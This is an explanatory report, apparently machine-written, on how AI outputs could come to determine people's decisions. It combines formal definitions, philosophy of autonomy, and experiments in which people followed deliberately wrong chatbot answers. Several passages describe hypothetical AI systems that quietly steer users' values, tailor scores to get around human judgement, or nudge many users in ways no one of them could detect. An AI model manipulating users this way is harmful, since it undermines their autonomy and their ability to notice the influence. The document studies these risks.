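# Whether and how AI outputs could come to determine human decisions

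## What would it mean for AI outputs to determine human decisions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply much of the information and advice that people act on. They score loan applicants, rank search results, draft letters, plan routes and answer questions about health, money and love. In most of these cases a person still makes the final choice, at least formally, by signing the form or sending the message. The question is whether that last step could become a formality, with the AI system's output settling what the person does. Philosophers of autonomy, experimental psychologists and researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how advanced AI could cause serious harm) have each studied parts of this question. It differs from the better-known worry that AI systems might seize power or escape control, because here people keep their jobs and votes and still sign off on decisions.

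In this report, an AI output is anything an AI system gives a person that bears on a choice, such as an answer, a score, a ranking, a draft or a plan. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce outputs in conversation. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or products that a person sees. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, counted an average of 3.64 billion daily users across its apps in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that carry out tasks of many steps, which can include opening files, running commands and changing documents. OpenAI's two agent products,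 ChatGPT Work and Codex, had more than 35 million weekly users by late September, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Codex alone had passed 5 million only at the end of May, according to company counts collected by The Next Web (2026).

These are the companies' own figures, and they measure use. Meta's total includes WhatsApp and Messenger, where people mostly write to each other, so not everyone counted looks at a ranked feed. How much this use affects people's decisions is a separate question, which can't be answered until that effect is defined.

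### A loan officer and her screen

A bank loan officer opens an application for $20,000. Next to the applicant's income and debts, the screen shows an AI system's recommendation to decline. She reads the file, thinks for a minute and declines. Whether the AI determined her decision depends on things the screen does not show, including how the bank has divided the work.

In this case the AI recommends and a person decides. The bank could instead let the AI decide alone, say for every loan under $2,000, and the officer would learn of those loans from a monthly summary. No person would then decide on those applications, so strictly speaking the AI's output would not determine a human decision about them. The human decisions would have been made earlier, by whoever bought the system and set the $2,000 limit.

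Or the bank could have the AI select the information and the options without recommending one. The system summarizes forty pages of bank statements in six lines and offers the officer two loan products out of a dozen. If the six lines leave out the bonus that the applicant receives every December, the applicant looks poorer to her than they are, and if both products carry a high interest rate, the applicant pays a high rate whichever she picks. Much ordinary assistant use is similar. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT as helping people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". OpenAI wrote that for advertisers, to whom it was selling space beside those conversations (it also says that the ads do not influence the answers), so it had a motive to exaggerate how much people decide there. Still, the description fairly captures what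 happens when somebody asks an assistant which accounting software to buy.

The AI may also have shaped the person's goals. After ten years with the system, the loan officer may have absorbed its criteria for a good borrower and come to care about the things it scores. She would then decline the same people without the system, and someone who watched her for a day would conclude that she was exercising her own judgement.

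Real deployments mix these arrangements freely. An assistant may summarise the evidence, suggest the criteria and recommend an option in a single reply.

### Two definitions

It helps to write the decision as a function:

D = f(H, A, U)

D is the decision, H is the person's own values, knowledge and reasoning, and A is the AI output. U is chance, such as a distraction or a misclick, and f is whatever process turns H, A and U into D.

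A decision D is *downstream of* an AI output A if replacing A with a different output, while keeping H the same, would have changed D or the probabilities of the possible decisions. It is enough for one alternative output to have this effect.

An AI output *determines* a decision if, given that output, the decision would have been the same whatever the person valued, knew or reasoned. Formally, with A held fixed, f(h, A, U) = f(h′, A, U) for every pair of possible people h and h′. The decision may still vary by chance.

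The second condition is far harder to meet. One output that would have made a difference is enough to show that a decision is downstream, but showing that an output determined the decision requires ruling out every difference the person could have made. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mentions a driver who hears the recommended turn, infers that there must be traffic ahead, and takes a different route. Her choice is downstream of the advice, since without it she would have driven into the jam, but the advice did not determine it, because she chose the route using her own knowledge of the town. Most informed choices are downstream of something in this way, such as a weather forecast or a friend's remark, and that is no cause for alarm.

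An AI output counts as determining a decision only if the decision also depends on the output. Suppose the law forbids loans to anyone under eighteen. For a given AI output, the officer's decision on a seventeen-year-old is the same whatever she thinks, but the AI has nothing to do with it, because the decision would be the same for every output too.

"Whatever the person valued, knew or reasoned" should also be limited to the people who might plausibly hold the job, the facts they might plausibly know and the arguments that might occur to them. Taken literally, the phrase includes officers with delusional beliefs about the computer, and no recommendation would then count as determining a decision. Within the limited range, determination comes in degrees. A recommendation that any officer at the bank would follow, including one who had just found a mistake in the file, determines the decision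 more firmly than one that only tired or new officers would follow.

One of a system's outputs can determine a decision while another leaves it open. If the bank's software blocks any loan that the AI marks "decline" but lets the officer consider those marked "approve", she signs off on both kinds but decides only the second. Systems that screen job applicants often work this way, rejecting some candidates before any human reads their applications.

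### Agreement and the follow rate

Counting how often people agree with the AI is a poor way to check whether it determines their decisions, because they might have reached the same answers without it. Suppose the officer ends up agreeing with the system in 95 of 100 applications, but would have reached the same answer in 80 of those with the system switched off. Such overlap is to be expected, since two competent judges of credit will agree about most borrowers.

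A better test is to switch the recommendation. Take a batch of applications and let a coin decide whether the officer sees "approve" or "decline", so that the files on each side are alike on average. Say she approves 20% of the applications when the screen shows "decline" and 90% when it shows "approve". The difference is the follow rate, meaning the change in the probability of a choice when the AI's recommendation is switched and all else is held fixed:

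0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

Behind this lies the idea that every application has two possible decisions attached, one for each recommendation, of which only one ever happens. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) calls these "potential decisions" and connects them to the methods that statisticians use for trials with imperfect compliance, where some patients do not take the treatment that the trial assigned to them. If the officer never does the opposite of what the screen shows out of sheer contrariness, the percentages sort the applications into groups. She approves 20 in 100 either way, she refuses 10 in 100 either way, and the other 70 go whichever way the recommendation goes. (If she is sometimes contrary, up to 80 could go with the recommendation, with as many as 10 going against it.)

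Putting the two sets of numbers together, for the same 100 applications, gives a fuller picture of her:

| | Goes with the recommendation | Same decision either way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends what she would have chosen unaided | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| AI recommends the opposite | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Her final decision goes against the AI's recommendation in 5 cases, and those must be cases in which it recommended the opposite of her own view and did not change her mind. That leaves 15 in which it did change her mind, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction. So the system changed 15 decisions, although she agreed with it in 95. In another 55, the AI recommended what she would have chosen anyway, but she would have followed the opposite recommendation too. Nobody notices those 55 while the system works as it does now, but if a faulty update reversed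 every recommendation, all 70 decisions in the left-hand column would reverse with it.

Research on judges shows that decisions can often match a recommendation even when it has little visible influence on them. Some American courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment, a score for the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges the score, found that it had little overall effect on their decisions.

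The trial does not show that the judges' follow rate was low, because it varied only whether a judge saw the score, not what the score was. In the loan example, such a trial could detect only the 15 changed decisions, and if about half of those were approvals and half refusals, the overall approval rate would hardly move. Something similar may have happened in court. The same analysis found tentative signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and harsher towards men whom it classed as risky, and shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average. The 2019 laboratory result that *Man and machine* cites, in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, is also a count of changed answers. It corresponds to the 15 in the table, and the figure corresponding to the 70 could have been almost anything.

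There is better evidence that the score did not determine the judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) set out a way to compare a person alone, an algorithm alone and a person with the algorithm, and applied it to the same risk score. Following the score mechanically would have misclassified more cases than the judges did, whether or not they had the score, for both missed court dates and new violent crime. Judges who had the score therefore departed from it, on average for the better, so their decisions still depended partly on something they contributed themselves.

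A follow rate of 1 means that the output determined the decision throughout the test. Every "approve" led to an approval and every "decline" to a refusal, so differences between the officers and files tested had no effect. A rate below 1 is ambiguous. A rate of 0.70 across a whole bank might come from officers who all weigh the advice and usually accept it, or from seven in ten who click through without reading and three who ignore the screen. In the second case, the output determines the decision for the seven. Telling the two cases apart requires an experiment that instead holds the recommendation fixed and changes what the officers know, for instance by adding to some files a pay slip that ought to reverse the answer.

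### When the person's request shapes the output

So far A has arrived from outside, as if the AI had produced it with no reference to the person. Often the person asked for it. People who come to ChatGPT, as OpenAI puts it to its advertisers, explain what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Their values and knowledge then enter the decision twice, once directly and once through the request. If r(H) is the request that a person with H would make, and g is the process by which the system turns requests into outputs, the decision becomes

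D = f(H, g(r(H)), U)

A route planner provides a simple example. A driver enters the hospital where her sister is staying, and follows each of the planner's twenty-three turns without judging it. Given the route, she would turn left at the church whatever she knew about the streets beyond, so the output determines that turn and all the others. But if she had wanted to go to the beach, she would have entered a different destination and every turn would have been different. The definition of determination holds the output, A, fixed, so it excludes the influence her wishes have on the output through her request. If the output is allowed to vary with her request, her wishes determine the trip as a whole.

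Whether an AI output determines a decision therefore depends on which decision one asks about, such as a single turn or the whole trip. A step that an AI output fully determines can still serve the person's own aim, which is one reason not to treat all reliance on AI as a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates deference from situational disempowerment, its term for having inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own, or actions that do not fit one's values. On this account, someone who uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered.

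The route planner is a favourable example, though, because a destination is easy to state in full and the driver finds out at the end whether she has arrived. Many requests include much less of what the person cares about. Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, describe users who asked it for romantic messages over fifty to a hundred exchanges or more, with requests such as "what should I say", and appeared to send the texts with little or no change. Such a user has conveyed an aim, perhaps to keep a partner, but little about what they feel or would want to say, so the system has to fill that in. Some users later regretted sending AI-drafted messages, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". Such cases are rare. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe potential for disempowerment of any one type, and the researchers could seldom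 observe what users did afterwards. Still, the cases show that the route-planner defence works only to the extent that the request contains what the person cares about, the output answers that request, and the person could tell if it did not.

The output can also depend on the person without any request from them, because the system has learned how they react. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a hypothetical loan manager who is too lenient towards applicants of his own racial group. An algorithm that has learned this from his past decisions could recommend a lower credit score for those applicants to offset his bias. For example, if he mentally adds 20 points for his own group, the algorithm subtracts 20 beforehand. The manager weighs every score himself, and a stricter manager might have decided differently given the same score, so no single output determines his decision. The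 outcome is still the one the algorithm targets, because it would have shown the stricter manager a different score.

This is awkward for the definition, which applies to one output at a time. An inspector who examined each score separately would see a manager using his judgement. The inspector would have to compare the scores that different managers receive for the same applicant to see that the manager's judgement no longer affects the result. The correction makes lending fairer in this example, but an algorithm could use the same technique to sell more loans.

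### Breadth, strength, depth and permanence

AI outputs can partly determine human decisions in several ways, so a yes-or-no answer would leave out most of what matters. Four measures distinguish these ways.

Breadth is how many decisions AI outputs determine. They might determine only one clerk's decisions about small loans, or most of the decisions made by a country's banks, courts and households. Even a weak influence can change many decisions if it is broad. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users made one decision a week with its help, and the output changed only one in a hundred, 12 million decisions would change every week. If those users all consult the same model, the changes may also lean the same way, unlike changes caused by advice from a billion different friends.

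Strength is how firmly the output fixes each decision. For simple choices such as approve or decline, the follow rate (how often people follow the output) measures strength, provided that one also checks whether the person's knowledge and values could have changed the result. A planned route, for example, fixes each turn very firmly.

Route planners score close to zero on depth, which is whether the influence reaches the person's goals. A planner picks the streets but doesn't affect the driver's wish to visit a sister. By contrast, the influence is deep for a loan officer who has absorbed an AI system's idea of a good borrower. Her follow rate today might be zero because changing the recommendation no longer changes her decision, so an experiment that varied only today's recommendations would miss the system's influence on her. In terms of the function, earlier values of A have become part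 of H. Detecting this influence requires comparing her decisions over years with those of officers who never used the system, or with her own from before it was introduced.

Permanence is whether the determination can be undone. A driver who dislikes the planner can switch it off, at least at first. Oberman, in whose formal model reliance grows with use, describes someone who begins by checking the directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. Her goals have not changed, but being able to switch the planner off is less useful to her than it was. A bank that has let its experienced officers go has the same problem on a larger scale, and would need years to train new ones. If the AI has influenced a person's goals, permanence is harder to judge, because any wish to undo the change would have to come from goals the AI helped to form.

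## If every choice has causes, what is lost when the cause is an AI?

Suppose the loan officer has come to share the AI system's standard for a good borrower. In one sense this is not unusual. A manager trained her before the system arrived, and she grew up with a father who thought debt was shameful. She bought her car partly because of an advertisement and partly because her brother-in-law knows about cars. She never agreed to most of these influences and could not have avoided them all. If choices always have causes like these, it isn't obvious why anyone should mind when the cause is an AI output.

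The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) grants that everything people do is a response to circumstances over which they have no control. Autonomy, or self-government, therefore cannot require freedom from influence. An account of autonomy has to separate the influences that undermine it from those that merely contribute to it. Philosophers mostly agree that extreme cases, such as brainwashing and addiction, undermine autonomy, but they don't agree on why.

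### Causes that run through the person

The most general form of the objection rests on causal determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. If it is true, the distant past had already settled every choice, and an AI system changes nothing. Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) traces an early version of this view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a person is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wants.

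That version is too simple, as the entry shows with the example of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily takes the black one. Nothing prevented her from taking the blond puppy, and she would have taken it if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. A recommender system that had made an option unthinkable to someone over the years would leave that person in the same position, and asking whether they got what they wanted would not reveal it.

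Later compatibilists look instead at how a choice comes about. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process behind it responds to reasons, that is, whether a good enough reason would have led to a different choice. Their test shows that "determined" is ambiguous in the objection. A decision can be determined in the causal sense and still depend entirely on what the person values, because her values are among its causes. An AI output determines a decision, as defined earlier, only if her values, knowledge and reasoning would have made no difference. The officer's father gave her some of the values she decides with. If she would follow an AI's recommendation whatever she valued, those values have no effect on her decision, and that is a loss whether or not determinism is true.

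Older influences can also fail this test. On some accounts, if an upbringing leaves someone unable to question what she learned, the people who taught her govern her choices. An AI output can partly pass the test. The driver who takes every turn without thinking would presumably stop if the planner directed her into a river, so her habit still responds to some reasons. How much this protects her depends on how bad the directions must get before she notices.

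### Wanting to be told what to do

Harry Frankfurt offered a different compatibilist account in 1971. People have first-order desires, which are about what to do, and also desires about those desires. Someone might want to smoke but also want not to act on that craving. The second desire is what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a desire about which desire should move one to act. He compared two addicts who both have an irresistible desire for a drug. One wants to be free of it, so she takes the drug against her own will. The other is content to be an addict, and on Frankfurt's account she takes it of her own free will, although she could not have done otherwise.

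Suppose two people ask an assistant every evening what to do the next day, and always do it. One is ashamed of the habit and can't break it, while the other has thought about it and likes living this way. Both would have a follow rate of 1 in an experiment that switched the recommendations, but only the ashamed user resembles the unwilling addict.

Frankfurt held, however, that although the contented addict acts of her own free will, she does not *have* a free will, because she would have given in to the craving even if she had wanted to resist it. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote his remark that a person can feel this lack when she realises that her will matches her wishes by "only a happy chance". This describes the 55 loan decisions in which the officer got the result she would have wanted only because the AI happened to recommend it.

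Another difficulty is that the drug itself might have made the addict content. Similarly, the assistant might have praised its user whenever he asked for instructions and fed his doubts whenever he decided alone, until he was glad to stop deciding. *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981) also makes autonomy depend on whether a person identifies with what motivates him, but adds that the process of identification must meet conditions of its own. *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) quotes Dworkin's later wording, that influences must not make the process "in some way alien to the individual", a condition the manipulated user does not meet.

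Frankfurt refused to add a condition about how a person came to have their goals. In a passage quoted in the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he accepts that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and holds that the person would then be responsible for what follows from it. That may be defensible as a view about blame, but as a view about influence it leaves out too much, because it gives no grounds for objecting to a system that reshaped its users' goals and their attitudes to those goals together. Dworkin's condition at least makes the history of a goal relevant, as the measure of depth requires.

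Neither philosopher objects to deference as such. For Dworkin, a person can autonomously choose to live under someone else's orders, as a monk or a soldier does. Others, including Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar, require substantive independence. On their view, a person is not autonomous if other people severely constrain her choices, even if she freely entered that condition. The drawback of this requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), is that autonomy may become a label for ways of life the theorist approves of. If the contented user of the assistant became content through honest reflection, he is autonomous on Dworkin's view but probably not on Oshana's.

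### Professor Plum

Some philosophers think that these distinctions between good and bad causes cannot hold. The best-known argument begins with a case that Pereboom describes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, in which neuroscientists can alter Professor Plum's brain by remote control. Just before Plum starts to think about whether to kill White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish than it would have been. They know that this guarantees he will decide to kill White.

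It seems wrong to hold Plum responsible, even though he still passes the compatibilist tests. His desire to kill fits his second-order desires, he often reasons selfishly anyway, and he responds to reasons. To illustrate the last point, Pereboom supposes that the decision requires 15 units of egoism and that the scientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard of an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have required 16, and he would have let White live.

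Pereboom then changes the story one step at a time. In Case 2 the scientists program Plum at the start of his life and never intervene again. In Case 3 there are no scientists, and his home and community train him to be selfish. In Case 4 he is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so if Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he is not responsible in Case 4 either.

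If the argument works, the original objection is partly right. Someone whose choice was determined by an AI output deserves no less blame than someone whose choice was determined by her upbringing, because neither deserves any. But the argument covers only the blame people deserve simply for knowingly doing wrong, and it does not show that nothing else is lost when a person's values stop affecting what she does. Pereboom still sees a point in moral recommendations because they can help bring about better motives, which presupposes that people can respond to reasons.

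Hard-line compatibilists reply that Plum is, or may be, responsible even in Case 1. McKenna (2014) defends this reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument*. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, explain that he starts with the ordinary man in Case 4 and works backwards. An open-minded person should be undecided about whether that man is responsible and, if the cases really are alike, should stay undecided all the way back to Case 1. De Marco and Cyr also report Fischer's suggestion that people are reacting to such victims' loss of autonomy, and that responsibility does not require autonomy. This fits the loan officer well, because a bank can reasonably hold her to account for refusals she signed even if she had lost her say in them.

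Soft-line compatibilists accept that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 but look for a difference later in the series. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn 2026) argues that the button masks Plum's ability to decide on the basis of reasons, as bubble wrap keeps a glass from breaking without making it less fragile, and that determinism alone does not mask this ability. Masking comes in degrees, and it does not excuse someone who masks his own ability, such as a paramedic who handcuffs himself to a streetlight so that he cannot save a patient. On this view, it matters whether the loan officer stopped reading the files out of laziness or because the bank allowed her forty seconds for each.

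Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, goes further and denies that Plum acts intentionally at all when the button is used, because he reaches his decision through somebody else's. Replacing the scientists with a programmed device would not change this, since the device would carry out its designer's intentions. AI outputs only sometimes fit this account. A conversation with an AI assistant might lead a user to leave her husband without anyone at the company having intended it. This is closer to a case De Marco and Cyr describe, in which a freak electromagnetic storm gives a gentle woman called Natalie the values of a killer overnight. She then commits a murder, and anyone who thinks she is not responsible for it can't explain why by pointing to a manipulator.

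The dispute remains open, and Pereboom concedes that he cannot call a compatibilist irrational for having different intuitions. The most useful part of his story for thinking about AI advice may be that the manipulation is only as strong as it needs to be. An adviser can steer even a user who generally responds to reasons, if it can predict how much pressure will be enough on that occasion. The hypothetical algorithm that lowered scores to offset a loan manager's leniency worked the same way.

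### A reliable adviser with unchecked power

Deference can also be reasonable. Joseph Raz gave the classic argument for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He was writing mainly about governments, but the argument extends to advisers. A person normally has reason to accept an authority if she will probably act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by weighing those reasons herself. The directives should reflect those same reasons. Once she accepts the authority, its directive replaces her own weighing rather than counting as one more reason to weigh.

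The benefit comes from this replacement, drastic as it sounds. Suppose a pharmacist working alone misjudges 40 prescriptions in a thousand, and a checking system misjudges 10. If she follows the system only when she agrees with it, she will still get 40 wrong. To get only 10 wrong, she has to follow it even when she thinks it is mistaken. On Raz's account, then, an AI's outputs could determine all her decisions about drug interactions and she would be acting as she should.

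The limits of Raz's argument matter more for AI than its core does. Authority in his sense varies with the person and the subject, so an expert pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about drugs. The adviser must also serve reasons that the person already has, which an assistant does not do if it steers her towards a sponsor's product. Raz also left room to reject clear mistakes, even small ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong even if it is only slightly out, whereas an error of thousands may be impossible to spot without redoing the sum. Finally, in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Most people would include the choice of a husband or a friend, even if a machine could choose better.

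In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a person is unfree whenever somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, even if that power is never used. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master. The master may let him do as he likes for his whole life, but the slave knows he does so only by permission. A check on the master, such as a law that both can rely on, would make him free. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) quotes a definition from the same republican tradition that describes a free person as "not subject to the arbitrary power of another".

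Raz's and Pettit's accounts can disagree about the same adviser. Suppose a retired teacher has followed an AI system's advice about her savings for ten years. The advice has been better than anything she could have worked out herself, and the company behind the system means her well. But the company could change the system's advice at any time. No regulator would notice, she could not tell good advice from bad, and no other adviser would take her on. She is right to follow the advice by Raz's standard, but she is unfree by Pettit's because the advice is good only for as long as the company chooses.

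Pettit holds that only an agent, whether a person or a group, can dominate, so the dominating party in this example is the company, unless the AI system is itself an agent. He does not count advice she could easily ignore as interference, but he does count deception and hidden manipulation. If she could change advisers in an afternoon, or if outside auditors tested the system every month, the domination would shrink without any change in her follow rate.

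Krook imagines a more extreme adviser, a superintelligent AI that guards all humanity and always acts in its interest. He holds that no benefit could make up for the lost autonomy, and compares people under such a guardian to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery propaganda. The comparison does not quite support him, because he answers the propaganda with Frederick Douglass's testimony that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. That shows the slaves were not happy, but it leaves open what to think of people who really would be happy under the guardian. Pettit's argument does not depend on people being secretly unhappy, so it is the better objection to Krook's guardian.

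Raz and Pettit are also answering different questions, so Raz can be right that the teacher should take the advice today even if Pettit is right that she should want someone to have power over the company. Whether whole societies should deliberately accept such an arrangement is a separate dispute, which became heated in 2026.

### Situational disempowerment

Researchers who study real conversations need a definition they can apply to a transcript. Sharma and colleagues count someone as situationally disempowered to the extent that they misjudge the facts, make value judgements that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. A conversation with an assistant disempowers someone if it moves them in any of these directions. This has to be judged against how the person would have been without the conversation, because almost everyone has some inaccurate beliefs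 to begin with.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the land is degraded scrub, when endangered species live there. Or she might know the facts, but the conversation might pressure her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above the environment, against her own view. Or she might know the forest's importance and want to protect it, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment, which then fails to express her position. Each failure can also happen in reverse. For instance, the assistant might lead her to believe that worthless scrub is a precious forest.

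Changed behaviour is not in itself a sign of disempowerment, because most technology is meant to change behaviour. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to recognise what matters to her or to act on it. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars therefore doesn't count, but losing the ability to read a planning notice critically probably does. The researchers also look at what deference leads to, since it can be harmless, as when children defer to their parents or some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority over them.

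By this definition, an AI can determine a person's choices without disempowering them, as a route planner does when it determines each of a driver's turns. A misleading summary, which may shift a resident's opinion of the forest only slightly, still disempowers her to that extent. Because the definition depends on outcomes, it also leaves out Pettit's concern. If the retired teacher has accurate beliefs about her savings and uses them in line with her values, she is not situationally disempowered at all, however easily the company could change that.

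### Authentic values

This definition depends heavily on the word "authentic." Sharma and colleagues define values as deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and they hold that each person has to discover their own. But people get such principles from parents, schools, churches and friends. If the resident loves forests because her grandmother took her walking in one, it is hard to say why that love is authentic and a concern for jobs that she picked up from an assistant is not.

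Endorsing one's values after reflection does not settle whether one is autonomous. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life, judges it good and endorses her own submissiveness. Many people doubt that this makes her autonomous. If her reflection also needs approval from some higher reflection, the same doubt arises there, and so on without end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers of autonomy have mostly answered such worries by arguing that social ties and self-determination are compatible. They are surely right, but this doesn't settle which ties are good.

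Comparing how values form, as historical accounts of autonomy do, is a more promising way to find a person's authentic values than subtracting everything that society put there, which would leave nothing. Suppose the resident hears that the development would bring two hundred jobs, argues about it with her neighbours and changes her mind. If she later reflects on how this happened, she will probably stand by her new view. Suppose instead that for months an assistant replied warmly when she mentioned jobs and flatly when she mentioned birds. If she learned this, she might well want to reconsider. A value is more likely to be hers if she still holds it after learning how it formed, if she met people who disagreed, and if a good argument could still change her mind.

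Evidence alone can't settle whether the assistant's influence was bad for a user if it also shaped the standards by which she judges it, as with the addict whose drug made her content. Comparing her with people who never used the assistant, or with her earlier self, would show outsiders that she has changed, but they would still have to argue about whether the change was for the worse.

### What is new about an AI as an influence

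Parents, priests and newspapers can also fail any of these tests, so failing them is not unique to AI. AI advice does differ from theirs in some ways, mostly in degree.

One difference is that a single AI system can advise a great many people. Suppose 10,000 people face the same question, each asks a different friend, and each friend has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. About 500 people will get bad advice, and nearly always between 450 and 550. If they instead all ask one AI system that has the same 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is the same, but in the first case about 9,500 people have the right answer and may point out the mistake to the others, while nobody in the group can do that if the AI is wrong. Real systems vary their answers and have competitors,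 so actual cases will fall in between.

AI comes closest to differing in kind from earlier influences on people's choices when it combines mass reach with personal advice given in private. Newspapers and broadcasters have long reached large audiences, but they gave everyone the same words, which neighbours could discuss and rivals could attack. Friends and doctors fit their advice to the person, but each of them knows only so many people. An assistant can fit its advice to each member of a mass audience, and each user sees only their own conversation. If it nudged a million people in one direction with a million different arguments, no single user would be able to notice.

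AI assistants differ from human advisers in how often people can consult them. People used to consult a mentor every few weeks and decide many things alone in between, which taught them how good their own judgement was. Someone with an AI assistant on their phone can ask it for advice before sending each message. Parents are a constant presence too, but children grow up and leave home, and most parents want them to. A company that earns money when people use its assistant has less reason to want them to stop needing it.

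An AI system also has no human stake in the results of its advice. A neighbour who argues for clearing a forest will have to live in the town without it, and a doctor who recommends an operation can lose her reputation if it goes badly. Lacking a stake can be an advantage, since a car salesman's commission makes him a worse adviser. But a person advised by an AI lacks an adviser who would suffer with them if the advice was bad. Courts could give the company behind an assistant a similar stake by making it pay for the harm.

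## How far do people follow AI advice today?

To measure how often people follow AI advice, experimenters have to control what the AI recommends and make it wrong some of the time. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026 with chatbots like those people use at home and at work. Participants often accepted wrong answers, though less often when they were sure of their own answer or had just seen the chatbot fail.

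### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Each person tried seven short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, although the obvious answer is 10.

Some participants worked alone, while others could consult ChatGPT on the same screen as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation.

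In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory. Those who had the assistant opened it for slightly more than half of the puzzles. After opening it, they adopted its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but keeps thinking about the problem.

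The 79.8% figure overstates how often the assistant changed people's answers. People who worked alone solved only 45.8% of the puzzles, so many of those who accepted the tempting answer would probably have given it anyway. A fairer measure is how much accuracy depended on the assistant's answer across all the puzzles, whether or not people opened it. People with access to the assistant solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. The difference, about 0.40, is their follow rate. When they opened the assistant, they answered correctly 92.7% of the time with good advice and at most 20.2% of the time with bad advice, so the follow rate was at least 0.72. The overall rate is lower mainly because people often didn't open the assistant.

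Having the assistant also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those who worked alone, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the other group, and accepted right advice slightly more often. Because they received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. The assistant still influenced people's answers. Among those who used it at least twice, the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice shrank only from about 50 percentage points to 44.

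People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoy effortful thinking, were less likely to do so. The two Wharton business school researchers argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do (Wharton, 2026). Seven brain-teasers can't support a claim that broad, but they show that many people will accept a wrong answer they could have checked with a minute's arithmetic.

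### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Outside a puzzle test, people can often decline to decide. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave participants that option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that their language model nearly always got wrong.

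In the first experiment, people answered "I don't know" 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. A later experiment, which also measured accuracy and confidence, found that with AI available, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people won ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. AI reduced "I don't know" answers just as much when its advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

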